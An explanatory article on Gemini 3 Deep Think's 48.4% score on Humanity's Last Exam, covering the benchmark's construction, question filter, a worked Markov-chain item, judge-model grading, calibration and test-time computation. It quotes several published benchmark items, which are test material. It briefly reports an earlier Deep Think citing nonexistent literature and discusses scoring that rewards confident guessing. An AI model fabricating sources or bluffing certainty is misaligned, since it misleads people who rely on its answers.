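# Gemini 3 Deep Think's 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, February 2026

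## What are Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Deep Think?

On 12 February 2026, Google announced an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini AI models that uses extra computation on hard problems before answering. The company reported that the upgraded mode correctly answered 48.4% of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) without outside tools. The exam is a public set of 2,500 academic questions in more than 100 subjects, which specialists wrote to be too hard for the AI models of late 2024. A score of 48.4% means about 1,210 correct answers. When the exam came out in January 2025, every model its creators tested scored below 10%.

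Google announced the result in a blog post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, at the top of a list of scores that also covered abstract puzzles, programming and mathematics. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, could use the upgraded mode in the Gemini app from the same day. Google also made Deep Think available for the first time through its API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, but only to selected researchers, engineers and companies. Outsiders therefore had no easy way to rerun all 2,500 questions at launch, and the 48.4% is Google's own measurement.

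The post also described how early users had worked with Deep Think. Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, had it review a technical paper, and it found a logical flaw that the human peer reviewers had missed. The Wang Lab at Duke University used it to design a recipe for growing thin films larger than 100 micrometres, a target that was hard to reach with earlier methods. These examples are closer to real scientific work than exam questions are. But Google chose them, and they can't be used to rank models, which requires a shared test with a fixed scoring rule.

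### Why older tests stopped separating the best models

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. A benchmark is useful only as long as the models get different scores. For several years the standard general benchmark for language models was MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a test of 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and most models of 2020 did little better. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, beat guessing by almost 20 percentage points but still scored below 45%.

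Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (September 2024) reported that OpenAI's newest model performed near the ceiling on all the most popular benchmarks, including MMLU. Researchers call this saturation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the threshold at about 90%. Once many models score above that, a benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading ones.

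The trouble starts at 90% rather than 99% partly because MMLU has mistakes in it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In some questions the official answer is wrong, in others two options are right or none is, and some are too unclear to answer. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

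A solver that always gives the true answer would get full marks on the sound questions, but would score on the flawed ones only when its answer happened to match the official one. Its total would be between about 93.5% and 100%. A model at 92% could therefore already be close to the best score possible through knowledge alone, and a one-point lead over a rival may come entirely from the flawed questions.

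Gema and colleagues showed that errors of this kind can change a ranking. One of Meta's Llama 3.1 models came 16th on the full set of virology questions, but joint first when only the sound questions were counted. Virology is an extreme case, and rankings presumably change less over the full test. The researchers also noticed that in formal logic and professional law, models sometimes did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Good reasoning should not lead a model to the same wrong answer as the test, so they took this as possible evidence that the models had memorised parts of the test during training.

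*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for recent leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, whose developers now favour harder tests, including HLE. The same paper notes that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a company may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing. Still, MMLU fits a wider pattern. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems from 2021, rose from under 10% to above 90% in about three years. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the yearly AI Index report, found that tests expected to last for years now saturate within months.

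### Who made the exam, and when

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, both in San Francisco, built HLE. CAIS, a nonprofit founded in 2022, studies large-scale risks from AI. Scale AI is a company that supplies data and evaluation services to businesses and public bodies that build AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded and directs CAIS, led the effort. He was also the first author of the MMLU paper and had released MATH, two earlier tests that were becoming too easy for leading models.

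Hendrycks told the New York Times that the idea came from a conversation with Elon Musk, as McKenna (2025) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. Musk looked at some MMLU questions, complained that they were "undergrad level" and said he wanted things "that a world-class expert could do". This is Hendrycks's own account, but it fits the makers' call for questions, in which they worried that when tests become too easy, nobody can distinguish a system that aces undergraduate exams from one that can contribute to research. McKenna also describes Hendrycks as an adviser to Scale AI and to xAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with Google. These ties are a reason to welcome outside checks on the exam, which anyone can make because the makers published the questions with their answers.

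The exam's organizers called for questions on 16 September 2024, with a deadline of 1 November and a prize pool of $500,000. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and the organizers kept only questions that the leading models at the time had failed. They released the exam in January 2025, then with 3,000 questions. The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes its design. In Scale AI's launch announcement, Hendrycks recalled how quickly models had mastered the MATH benchmark and said of the new exam's difficulty, "We will see how long that lasts."

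The version in use today is slightly smaller. After the release, the makers ran a programme until 21 March 2025 that paid members of the public to report serious errors. They removed the questions that were correctly flagged and others that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. They finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page that hosts the makers' leaderboard. Articles from early 2025 that mention 3,000 questions refer to the older version. The change makes little difference when comparing scores, because the models of the time did about equally well on both versions.

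*Nature* received the makers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it online on 28 January 2026, about two weeks before Google's announcement. The paper shortens the exam's name to HLE. The preprint by Phan and colleagues had come out a year earlier, although Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) presented the *Nature* paper as the first account of the exam's design. Because the review took so long, the results were out of date when the journal published them. The highest score in the paper's main table is 25.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-5, and Google's figure was almost double that.

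The makers meant Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to be the last broad academic test made of questions with fixed answers, but they did not expect it to be the last test of AI. In their call for questions, they wrote that future systems would eventually surpass every static benchmark anyone could create, and in the *Nature* paper they hoped that HLE would speed up the move to more open-ended tests.

### What Deep Think is

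Deep Think is a mode of Gemini. Subscribers select a Gemini model in the app and turn on Deep Think in the prompt box. The model then takes longer to respond, exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel before it gives one answer.

Google has called the system that scored 48.4% both "Gemini 3 Deep Think" and "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think". The first name also refers to an earlier version, which Doshi (2025) announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* on 4 December 2025, with a score of 41.0% on HLE without tools. The February 2026 upgrade, which scored 48.4%, was released under the same name. A week later, Google released a new general model, which Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* described as the "core intelligence" behind the upgrade. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now lists the February result under the newer name.

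### What the 48.4% counts

Every question in HLE is closed-ended, meaning it has one fixed answer that a computer can check. Some questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer such as a number or a name. One asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. HLE excludes open-ended questions, such as requests to design an experiment or judge which of two theories is more promising. This restriction makes it easy to mark 2,500 answers the same way for every model, but it also limits the exam to questions whose answers are already known.

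"No tools" means the model answers from what it learned in training and its own reasoning. "With tools" means it may also search the web and run code. The same Deep Think system scored 53.4% when Google allowed both, five points more than without tools. The two settings differ somewhat like a closed-book and an open-book exam, so comparing one company's no-tools score with another's with-tools score is not very informative.

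Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right when only one final answer per question counts. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods document for the February results, gives it as the default for all its Gemini scores. For one other benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter physics, Google used pass@8, which counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a question on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The HLE score is pass@1, so although Deep Think may consider many answers internally, it must commit to one and gets no credit for a right answer it considered and dropped.

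Much of the public interest in the score came from its perceived link to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition or test. McKenna describes AGI as a machine with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and adds that OpenAI expects such a system to produce new scientific research. HLE's makers wrote in the *Nature* paper that high accuracy on the exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself be a sign of AGI or of an ability to do research independently.

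## What do the exam's questions test?

HLE's makers kept only questions that the leading models of late 2024 got wrong, so what the exam tests depends partly on what academics know and partly on where those models were weak.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organizers split the $500,000 prize pool in half, paying $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which some academics probably valued more than the $500 prize.

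Contributors entered their questions on a website that tried them on several models at once. Cesare Ardito, a University of Manchester mathematician who got two questions into the exam, described the procedure in a blog post, *Humanity's last exam* (2025). He typed in a question and, separately, its answer. Three basic models tried the question first. If all three failed, two advanced models tried it, and he could submit it only if they failed too.

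The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts of this kind, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and about 13,000, fewer than one in five, produced a question the models couldn't answer. Some of the rest were presumably unfinished drafts, but Ardito's experience suggests that the models solved many of them. He began with group theory at the level of a good undergraduate and moved on to topics from his master's degree, but at first the models answered all his questions.

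The 13,000 questions then went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, whom Scale AI had recruited through Outlier, its platform for expert work. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a fixed rubric and told its author how to improve it. About 6,000 questions passed this round. In the second, organizers and trained reviewers approved or rejected each remaining question. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, which is one reason the answer key contains errors.

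Scale Labs says the public set had 2,700 questions after the second round, fewer than the 3,000 the makers announced at launch. The makers also kept a private set of similar difficulty. During the clean-up that cut the public set to 2,500, they looked for searchable questions by comparing how models did on each question with and without a search tool. If a model answered correctly only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

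### The filter

An exact-match question, which has no options to choose from, passed the model screening only if every model tested answered it incorrectly, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model answered it correctly. For questions with images, the *Nature* paper lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions were also tested on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images.

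The makers let a multiple-choice question through the filter even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. If six models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Without the allowance, the filter would therefore have thrown out roughly three quarters of such questions. The chance that no more than one model is right is about 66%, so with the allowance it would have thrown out about a third.

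Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so a question could also survive the filter even if a model had, for example, a 30% chance of solving it. This is how o1, which was used in the filter, later scored 8.0% on the finished exam. The makers could have filtered much more aggressively but chose to leave these questions in. They warn that small changes in scores close to zero are weak evidence of progress, though that caution hardly applies to a score of 48.4%.

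According to the *Nature* paper, models scored below 10% at launch partly because the exam's makers had removed most of the questions those models could answer. In January 2025, models would have scored higher on equally advanced questions chosen without this filter, and the later rise would have looked less steep.

### Subjects and formats

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, more than biology and medicine, computer science, physics and the humanities combined. The question counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

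| Subject | Share of the exam | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 |
| Other | 9% | 225 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 |

The exam's makers wanted this emphasis because they see hard mathematics as a test of reasoning that is useful in many fields. Mathematics also suits the format, because many problems have a single number as the answer. But the emphasis means that the total score mostly measures performance in a few technical subjects. A model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.7. A model could reach 48.4% by answering every mathematics question correctly and only one in eight of the others. Real models are unlikely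 to be that uneven, but two models with the same total may have quite different strengths.

About 24% of the questions, or 600, are multiple-choice, and the other 1,900 or so are exact-match. Around 14%, or 350, can't be answered without looking at an image. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options each. If all of them had exactly five, guessing at random on them would get about 120 right, or 4.8% of the whole exam. GPT-4o scored only 2.7%. That can happen because the filter favoured questions with a tempting wrong answer, and a model that picks the tempting answer does worse on those than one that guesses at random.

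### Long reasoning and rare knowledge

Some of the published samples are almost purely questions of fact. One is about how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone is a sesamoid, which means it is embedded in a tendon, like the human kneecap. It lies in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The number would be hard to work out by reasoning, without having dissected a hummingbird or read the work of someone who had.

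The question about Jason, the leader of the Argonauts in Greek myth, also depends on facts. To name his maternal great-grandfather, a solver has to find his mother, then one of her parents, then that parent's father. Ancient authors disagree about the mother's name, so the solver may also have to guess which version the question's author had in mind. Another sample, which Texas A&M (2026) reprinted, gives a transliterated inscription to translate. It comes from a Roman-era tombstone and was written in Palmyrene, the script of ancient Palmyra in Syria.

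The Biblical Hebrew question requires both knowledge and careful work. It gives Psalm 104:7 and asks for every closed syllable, meaning every syllable that ends in a consonant sound. The solver must follow recent research on the Tiberian tradition, a medieval system for pronouncing the Hebrew Bible. Scholars have reconstructed parts of it from sources such as manuscripts in which Karaite Jews transcribed the text. The solver then has to apply that research to each word of the verse, and one wrong syllable makes the whole answer wrong.

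Questions at the other end supply most of what a solver needs. One of the mathematics samples defines an unusual object, a "natural cotransformation", by reversing a standard definition, and then asks how many there are in a particular case. Looking up the term would not help much if the author coined it for the question. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which publishes models' results on individual HLE questions, lists a similar one that includes a short program for generating artificial data. The solver has to pick the statistical model that matches it. None of the AI models in the lab's records answered correctly.

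Other questions in the same records are difficult for more ordinary reasons. In one, the solver must work out which pairs of six television actors appeared together in a miniseries or a single season between 2017 and 2022, draw the network of those pairs, and describe its shape. Each fact is easy to find, but there are many pairs to check, and 44% of the recorded attempts succeeded. Another question is about a Japanese incense game whose 52 patterns correspond to chapters of *The Tale of Genji*. The solver must identify the pattern for chapter 39, and 78% of the attempts were correct.

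In the *Nature* paper, the exam's makers wrote that questions typically need graduate-level expertise or test knowledge of very specific topics, such as trivia and local customs. The reviewers' instructions, which Phan and colleagues reproduced, also allowed trivia. This description is looser than the common one, which is often that all the questions are graduate-level. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, for example, said that the problems required graduate-level expertise.

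"Graduate-level" fits the Hebrew question well, since it takes training to follow the research and apply it. Anyone with a good dictionary of mythology could attempt the Jason question, so the term describes it poorly. The hummingbird question is hard because so few people have ever had a reason to learn the answer. Most biologists with doctorates would not know it, but a specialist in bird anatomy might recall it at once.

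Ardito's account suggests that the filter pushed contributors towards this sort of rarity. Most of his difficult master's-level questions got past the basic models, but o1 then solved them on the first try. He had expected Galois theory, a branch of algebra, to cause trouble because similar-looking problems can have very different answers, but none of his questions on it got through. He had more success with modular representation theory, the subject of his doctorate, where he could use theorems that few people know. He thought these questions were less common in the training data than the ones the models had solved, but not necessarily harder.

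This is one mathematician's experience, and he kept no record of his failed questions. It is still useful evidence, because the published exam contains only the successful ones. It also suggests that some of the low scores at launch may have reflected gaps in the models' training data, which more data can fill without any improvement in reasoning.

The makers required questions to be precise and unambiguous. Confusing wording could in theory also have beaten the models, but Demosthenes Patramanis, an Oxford philosophy lecturer who wrote two of the questions, said in Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* that this was not the point. The 2,500 questions are not officially labelled as testing reasoning or knowledge, although HLE-Diamond, a later 1,000-question version, is half reasoning and half knowledge.

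### A worked example

One of the published computer science questions is about graphs and needs no rare facts. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges that join some pairs of them. Two vertices joined by an edge are neighbours.

The question describes a random process that moves an edge around a graph. At any moment the process sits on one edge, whose two ends have the labels 0 and 1. If the edge joins vertices *u* and *v*, there are two possible states, (*u*, *v*) and (*v*, *u*). Each step works as follows:

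1. Choose end 0 or end 1, with probability 1/2 each.
2. Replace the vertex at that end with a random neighbour of the vertex at the other end. All neighbours are equally likely, including the vertex that was there before.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. The question is which class of graphs guarantees that the chain settles into the uniform distribution, where every state is equally likely, wherever it starts. There are five options:

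- A: all non-bipartite regular graphs
- B: all connected cubic graphs
- C: all connected graphs
- D: all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: all connected bipartite graphs

In a regular graph every vertex has the same number of neighbours, and in a cubic graph that number is three. A graph is connected if a path of edges leads from any vertex to any other. It is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one.

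The uniform distribution is stationary on every graph, meaning that if all states are equally likely now, they will still be equally likely after the next step. Consider a move from (*u*, *v*) to (*w*, *v*), and let *d* be the number of neighbours of *v*. The chain chooses end 0 with probability 1/2 and then picks *w* with probability 1/*d*, so the move has probability 1/(2*d*). The move back from (*w*, *v*) to (*u*, *v*) has the same probability, because *v* and its neighbours have not changed. Every move is therefore as likely as its reverse, so when all states are equally likely, the flows between any two states cancel out.

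The chain could fail to get there in two ways. It could cycle through states in a fixed rhythm, but that can't happen here because it can always stay where it is. Or there might be states it can never reach from its starting point.

A disconnected graph has such states because an edge in one part cannot move to another. Two separate triangles form a regular, non-bipartite graph on which the chain fails, which rules out option A.

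A bipartite graph causes a less obvious problem. Suppose end 0 is on a red vertex and end 1 on a blue one. When the chain replaces the vertex at end 0, the new vertex is a neighbour of a blue vertex, so it is red too. End 0 therefore always stays red. The chain can't move between states with red at end 0 and states with blue at end 0, so it can't settle into a uniform distribution over both. This rules out E. It also rules out C, because some connected graphs are bipartite, and B, because the corners and edges of a cube form a connected cubic graph that is bipartite.

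Only D remains. A non-bipartite graph contains a cycle of odd length, and going around that cycle swaps the two ends of the edge. In the smallest case, a triangle with vertices *A*, *B* and *C*, the chain can move from (*A*, *B*) to (*C*, *B*), then to (*C*, *A*), then to (*B*, *A*). If the graph is also connected, the edge can slide along a path to the odd cycle, swap its ends there, and slide on to any other edge. The chain can therefore reach every state, so the answer is D.

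The wrong options are well chosen. In a more familiar process, a single marker moves from vertex to neighbouring vertex, and over time it visits each vertex in proportion to its number of neighbours. That distribution is uniform only on regular graphs. A solver who half remembers this result may choose A or B without noticing that the process in this question moves edges. Still, a final-year undergraduate who had taken a course on Markov chains could probably solve the problem, since the theory is standard and the difficulty lies in checking every case.

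### How answers are marked

In their standard instructions, the exam's makers ask the model for an explanation, a final answer, and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. They set the temperature to zero where it is adjustable, so the model always picks the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random.

The makers then give the question, the response and the official answer to a second language model, OpenAI's small o3-mini, which acts as the judge. A simple text comparison would mark too many correct answers wrong, such as 0.375 when the answer key has 3/8. The judge picks out the final answer from the response, compares it with the key, explains its decision and records "yes" or "no". It also records the stated confidence, or 100% if the response gave none.

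The judge's instructions forbid it from trying to solve the problem or arguing for an answer other than the official one. It may accept a number within a small margin of error, but it must mark an answer wrong for any other inconsistency or ambiguity.

Models get no credit for their explanations either. On the Markov-chain question, a model that writes "D" after a muddled argument gets the same credit as one that proves it. When Ardito tested his questions, some of the models' correct answers turned out to be guesses based on faulty reasoning. The exam's makers encouraged question writers to change such questions so that the guess would fail. Ardito tried this several times and it worked once, which gave him one of his two accepted questions.

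Using a different judge model can change a score slightly. Scale Labs notes that judge models and their instructions may differ on borderline cases, such as how many decimal places are enough, and asks anyone who runs the exam to publish the judge model and instructions they used.

### Stated confidence and calibration error

A model's stated confidence lets researchers measure its calibration error, which is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model should be right on about half of the questions it answers with 50% confidence.

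Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them it claims 90% confidence but gets only 8 right. Its accuracy in this group is 10%, so the gap is 80 points. On the other 20 it claims 50% confidence and gets 10 right, so there is no gap. HLE uses the root mean square, which squares each gap, averages the squares according to the number of questions in each group, and takes the square root:

√(0.8 × 80² + 0.2 × 0²) ≈ 72

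A plain average would give 64. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the measure especially penalizes a model that reports high confidence and is usually wrong.

When the exam launched, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%, and o1 had 83%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model tested only on the text questions, had the lowest error of the early models, at 73%. By late November 2026, Scale Labs listed errors of 20% to 57% for nine of its ten highest-scoring entries and gave no figure for the other.

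Part of this apparently large improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that reports 92% confidence on every question has a calibration error of about 89% if it gets 2.7% of the answers right. If its accuracy rises to 46% and its reported confidence stays the same, the error falls to 46%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

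Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough way to separate the two effects. The sum is the highest average confidence the model can have stated, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the root mean square gap. The table lists this sum for three models from the *Nature* paper and three from Scale's results of May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
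|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

GPT-5's average confidence must have been lower than GPT-4o's, since it was at most 75%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, higher accuracy alone could account for the whole fall in calibration error. Its error of 51% is about what a model with the same accuracy would get by giving 97% confidence on every question. Better calibration is clearly possible at this level of accuracy, since the second-highest entry on Scale's November list had a calibration error of only 20% with almost the same accuracy, 46.5%.

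Calibration error doesn't affect the headline score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model also gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. Under HLE's main measure, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model with a 10% chance of being right should always guess. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't remove this incentive, because it still has to give an answer.

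Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, would prefer to tell models in advance the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the threshold rises to 75%. With the one-point penalty, a model that answered all of HLE and got 48.4% right would have a net score of −3.2%. It could score higher by skipping the questions it was least likely to get right, if it could identify them.

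### What the format leaves out

The submission rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of subjective interpretation, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. The reviewers' instructions also ruled out proofs and questions that require the solver to explain why something is true. Much of what historians and literary scholars do is interpretation, so the humanities questions tend to be about things with a definite answer, such as syllables and translations. Mathematics questions can require the solver to work out how many objects of some kind exist, but not to give a new proof that they exist. Ardito, who had limited himself to questions with whole-number answers, remarked that there is more to mathematics than that.

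HLE also does not test whether a model can choose a problem. An expert has already decided that each question is worth asking, made sure that it has an answer, and reduced it to fit in a prompt. Researchers have to do all of this themselves, and they often find out after months that the question was a bad one. Some contributors drew on unpublished findings from their own experiments. A model that answers those questions correctly has matched a real result, but it has not had to design the experiment, notice faulty equipment, or decide what to try next.

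The exam doesn't test long projects. Each question stands alone, so the exam can't measure whether a model would keep track of a plan for several weeks or recover from an early mistake. It doesn't test ordinary office work either. The University of Sydney essay advised people whose jobs involve writing, project management or customer service to test models on their own tasks, since HLE scores are almost no help in choosing the best model for them.

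## How does Deep Think work, and how much does it add?

Gemini 3 Pro, the general model that Google released in November 2025, scored 37.5% on HLE without tools, and the February upgrade of Deep Think scored 48.4%. Deep Think's extra computation probably explains about a third of that difference. The rest came from a better underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why more computation per question helps

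A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer straight away, it must do all its reasoning in the computation for the first few tokens. If it writes out intermediate steps first, every extra token adds computation, and later steps can build on earlier ones. On the Markov-chain question, for example, a model could take the five options one at a time and look for a counterexample to each. Researchers call this extra work test-time computation because it happens while the model is answering and leaves the trained model unchanged.

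Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, explained the idea at a 2025 developers' conference organized by AI Engineer. According to the organizer's summary of his talk, a model may go through thousands or tens of thousands of extra steps before it answers, and it can learn when to stop. But extra tokens help only if the model has learned to use them well. Gemini learns this through reinforcement learning, in which it tries many tasks and is rewarded or penalized depending on whether its solution is correct. The trainers don't have to specify the steps it takes to reach that solution. After this training, the model can be given more time to think without being retrained.

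A model can also use the extra computation to follow several lines of reasoning at once. An early mistake in a single line can spoil everything after it, while separate lines may go wrong in different places. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared Deep Think to older methods such as self-consistency and Tree-of-Thought. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. In Tree-of-Thought, the model splits its reasoning into branches, evaluates the partial solutions and drops the weak ones.

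Extra computation usually brings diminishing returns. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots Deep Think's score on Olympiad-level proof problems against the computation it used. The January 2026 version climbed steadily to about 90%, but the graph has a logarithmic scale, on which each step to the right multiplies the computation, so each further gain of the same size took more computation than the last. On a set of PhD-level exercises, the score rose much less steadily, reaching 30% early, falling back, and ending at about 38%.

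### What Google has disclosed

Google gave its fullest account of the method in August 2025, when it released an earlier version based on Gemini 2.5. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), the model generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google also gave it more thinking time and developed new reinforcement learning techniques to encourage it to use longer reasoning paths.

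TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Rae as saying that the parallel chains of thought "can integrate with each other". In the article's example, the model tries a proof by contradiction on a mathematics problem while also testing solutions based on Rolle's theorem and Newton's inequalities. If the chains do exchange ideas in this way, Deep Think does more than run the same model several times and pick the most common answer.

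Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also describes some of the training. It lists extra reinforcement learning that can draw on more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. The card reports 34.8% on HLE for this version, against 21.6% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two systems differed in training as well as in thinking time, so the 13.2-point gain can't be attributed to test-time computation alone.

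Google also had a slower variant of the same model, which took hours on difficult problems and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The faster version for subscribers reached only the bronze standard in Google's internal tests. Thinking time probably explains part of that gap, although Google did not say what else differed.

Google has published less about the version that scored 48.4%. The February announcement didn't explain the mechanism. It also came without a model card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked on in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google has not said how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs, whether harder questions get more of them, or how many tokens it used per HLE question. TechTalks pointed out that Google also didn't disclose its new reinforcement learning method for the 2.5 version, though that method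 may be the key component.

Google also has not explained how Deep Think chooses its final answer. This is a serious gap, because the same set of attempts can produce very different scores depending on how the system chooses among them.

### A toy exam

Suppose a model takes an exam of 100 questions, each with one exact answer. The questions are of four types:

- On 30 questions the model is always right.
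- On 25 it tends to slip. Each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, and the wrong answers are different every time.
- On 20 there is a tempting mistake. Each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and otherwise the model always gives the same wrong answer.
- The last 25 depend on facts the model never learned, and it always gets them wrong.

With one attempt per question, the model can expect 30 + 10 + 6 = 46 correct answers. Now let it make five independent attempts at each question and submit the most common answer, choosing at random if there is a tie. On the questions where it slips, two right attempts are enough to win, because no wrong answer appears twice. The chance of getting at least two is:

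1 − 0.6⁵ − (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) ≈ 66%

The model also has a 26% chance of getting exactly one attempt right. It then has five different answers, and a random choice among them is right one time in five, which adds about 5 percentage points. Voting therefore raises accuracy on these questions from 40% to about 71%.

On the questions with a tempting mistake, voting makes the model less accurate than answering once. The right answer must come up in at least three of the five attempts to win, which happens only 16% of the time.

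A perfect checker, which recognises the right answer whenever it appears, needs only one of the five attempts to be right. It would raise accuracy to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, on questions where the model slips, and to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, on questions with a tempting mistake.

| Type of question | Number | Right with one attempt | Right with the most common of five | Right with five attempts and a perfect checker |
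|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Slips | 25 | 10 | 18 | 23 |
| Tempting mistake | 20 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Missing fact | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 51 | 70 |

The numbers are invented, and they make both methods look better than they would be in practice, because five attempts by one model are never fully independent. They still show that a net gain of five points can include some losses, and that a good way of checking answers can add more than the extra attempts alone.

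None of this helps when the model lacks a fact. A model that never learned how many tendons are in a hummingbird's tail may still be guessing after an hour of reasoning, and the longer reasoning may even make the guess seem more credible. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the earlier version several times cited mathematical literature that did not exist or did not contain the stated result, despite having access to web search.

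Google has built something closer to the checker. Luong and Mirrokni describe Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that runs on Deep Think. One component proposes a solution and another looks for flaws in it. If the flaws are small, a third component revises the solution, and if they are serious, the agent starts again. It can also report that it has failed. Aletheia scored about 46% on the PhD-level exercises, against about 38% for Deep Think alone, and used less computation. The agent can also search the web, which may account for some of its advantage. Google has not said whether Deep Think used a similar checker in its HLE test.

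### How much came from the better model

The December version of Deep Think, which scored 41.0%, ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Doshi told subscribers to choose that model from the menu before switching Deep Think on. The February upgrade, according to Google DeepMind's product page, is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 44.4% without tools on its own, as Google's page for the model shows. The four scores can therefore be set out by model and mode:

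| Underlying model | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think | Gain from Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 41.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 48.4% | 4.0 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 6.9 points | 7.4 points | |

Deep Think added about four points to either model, while the newer model added about seven with or without Deep Think. The newer model therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the total 10.9-point rise. Google's February table compared the upgraded Deep Think with the old Gemini 3 Pro, which made it look as if Deep Think had added all 10.9 points.

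The scores come from more than one test setup. Google measured the 48.4% itself, but according to Google DeepMind's methods document for the February results, the company took Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% from Scale's leaderboard. Scale Labs also measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.44%, two points higher than Google did, with a margin of error of about two points. If 46.44% is the right baseline, Deep Think added only 2.0 points.

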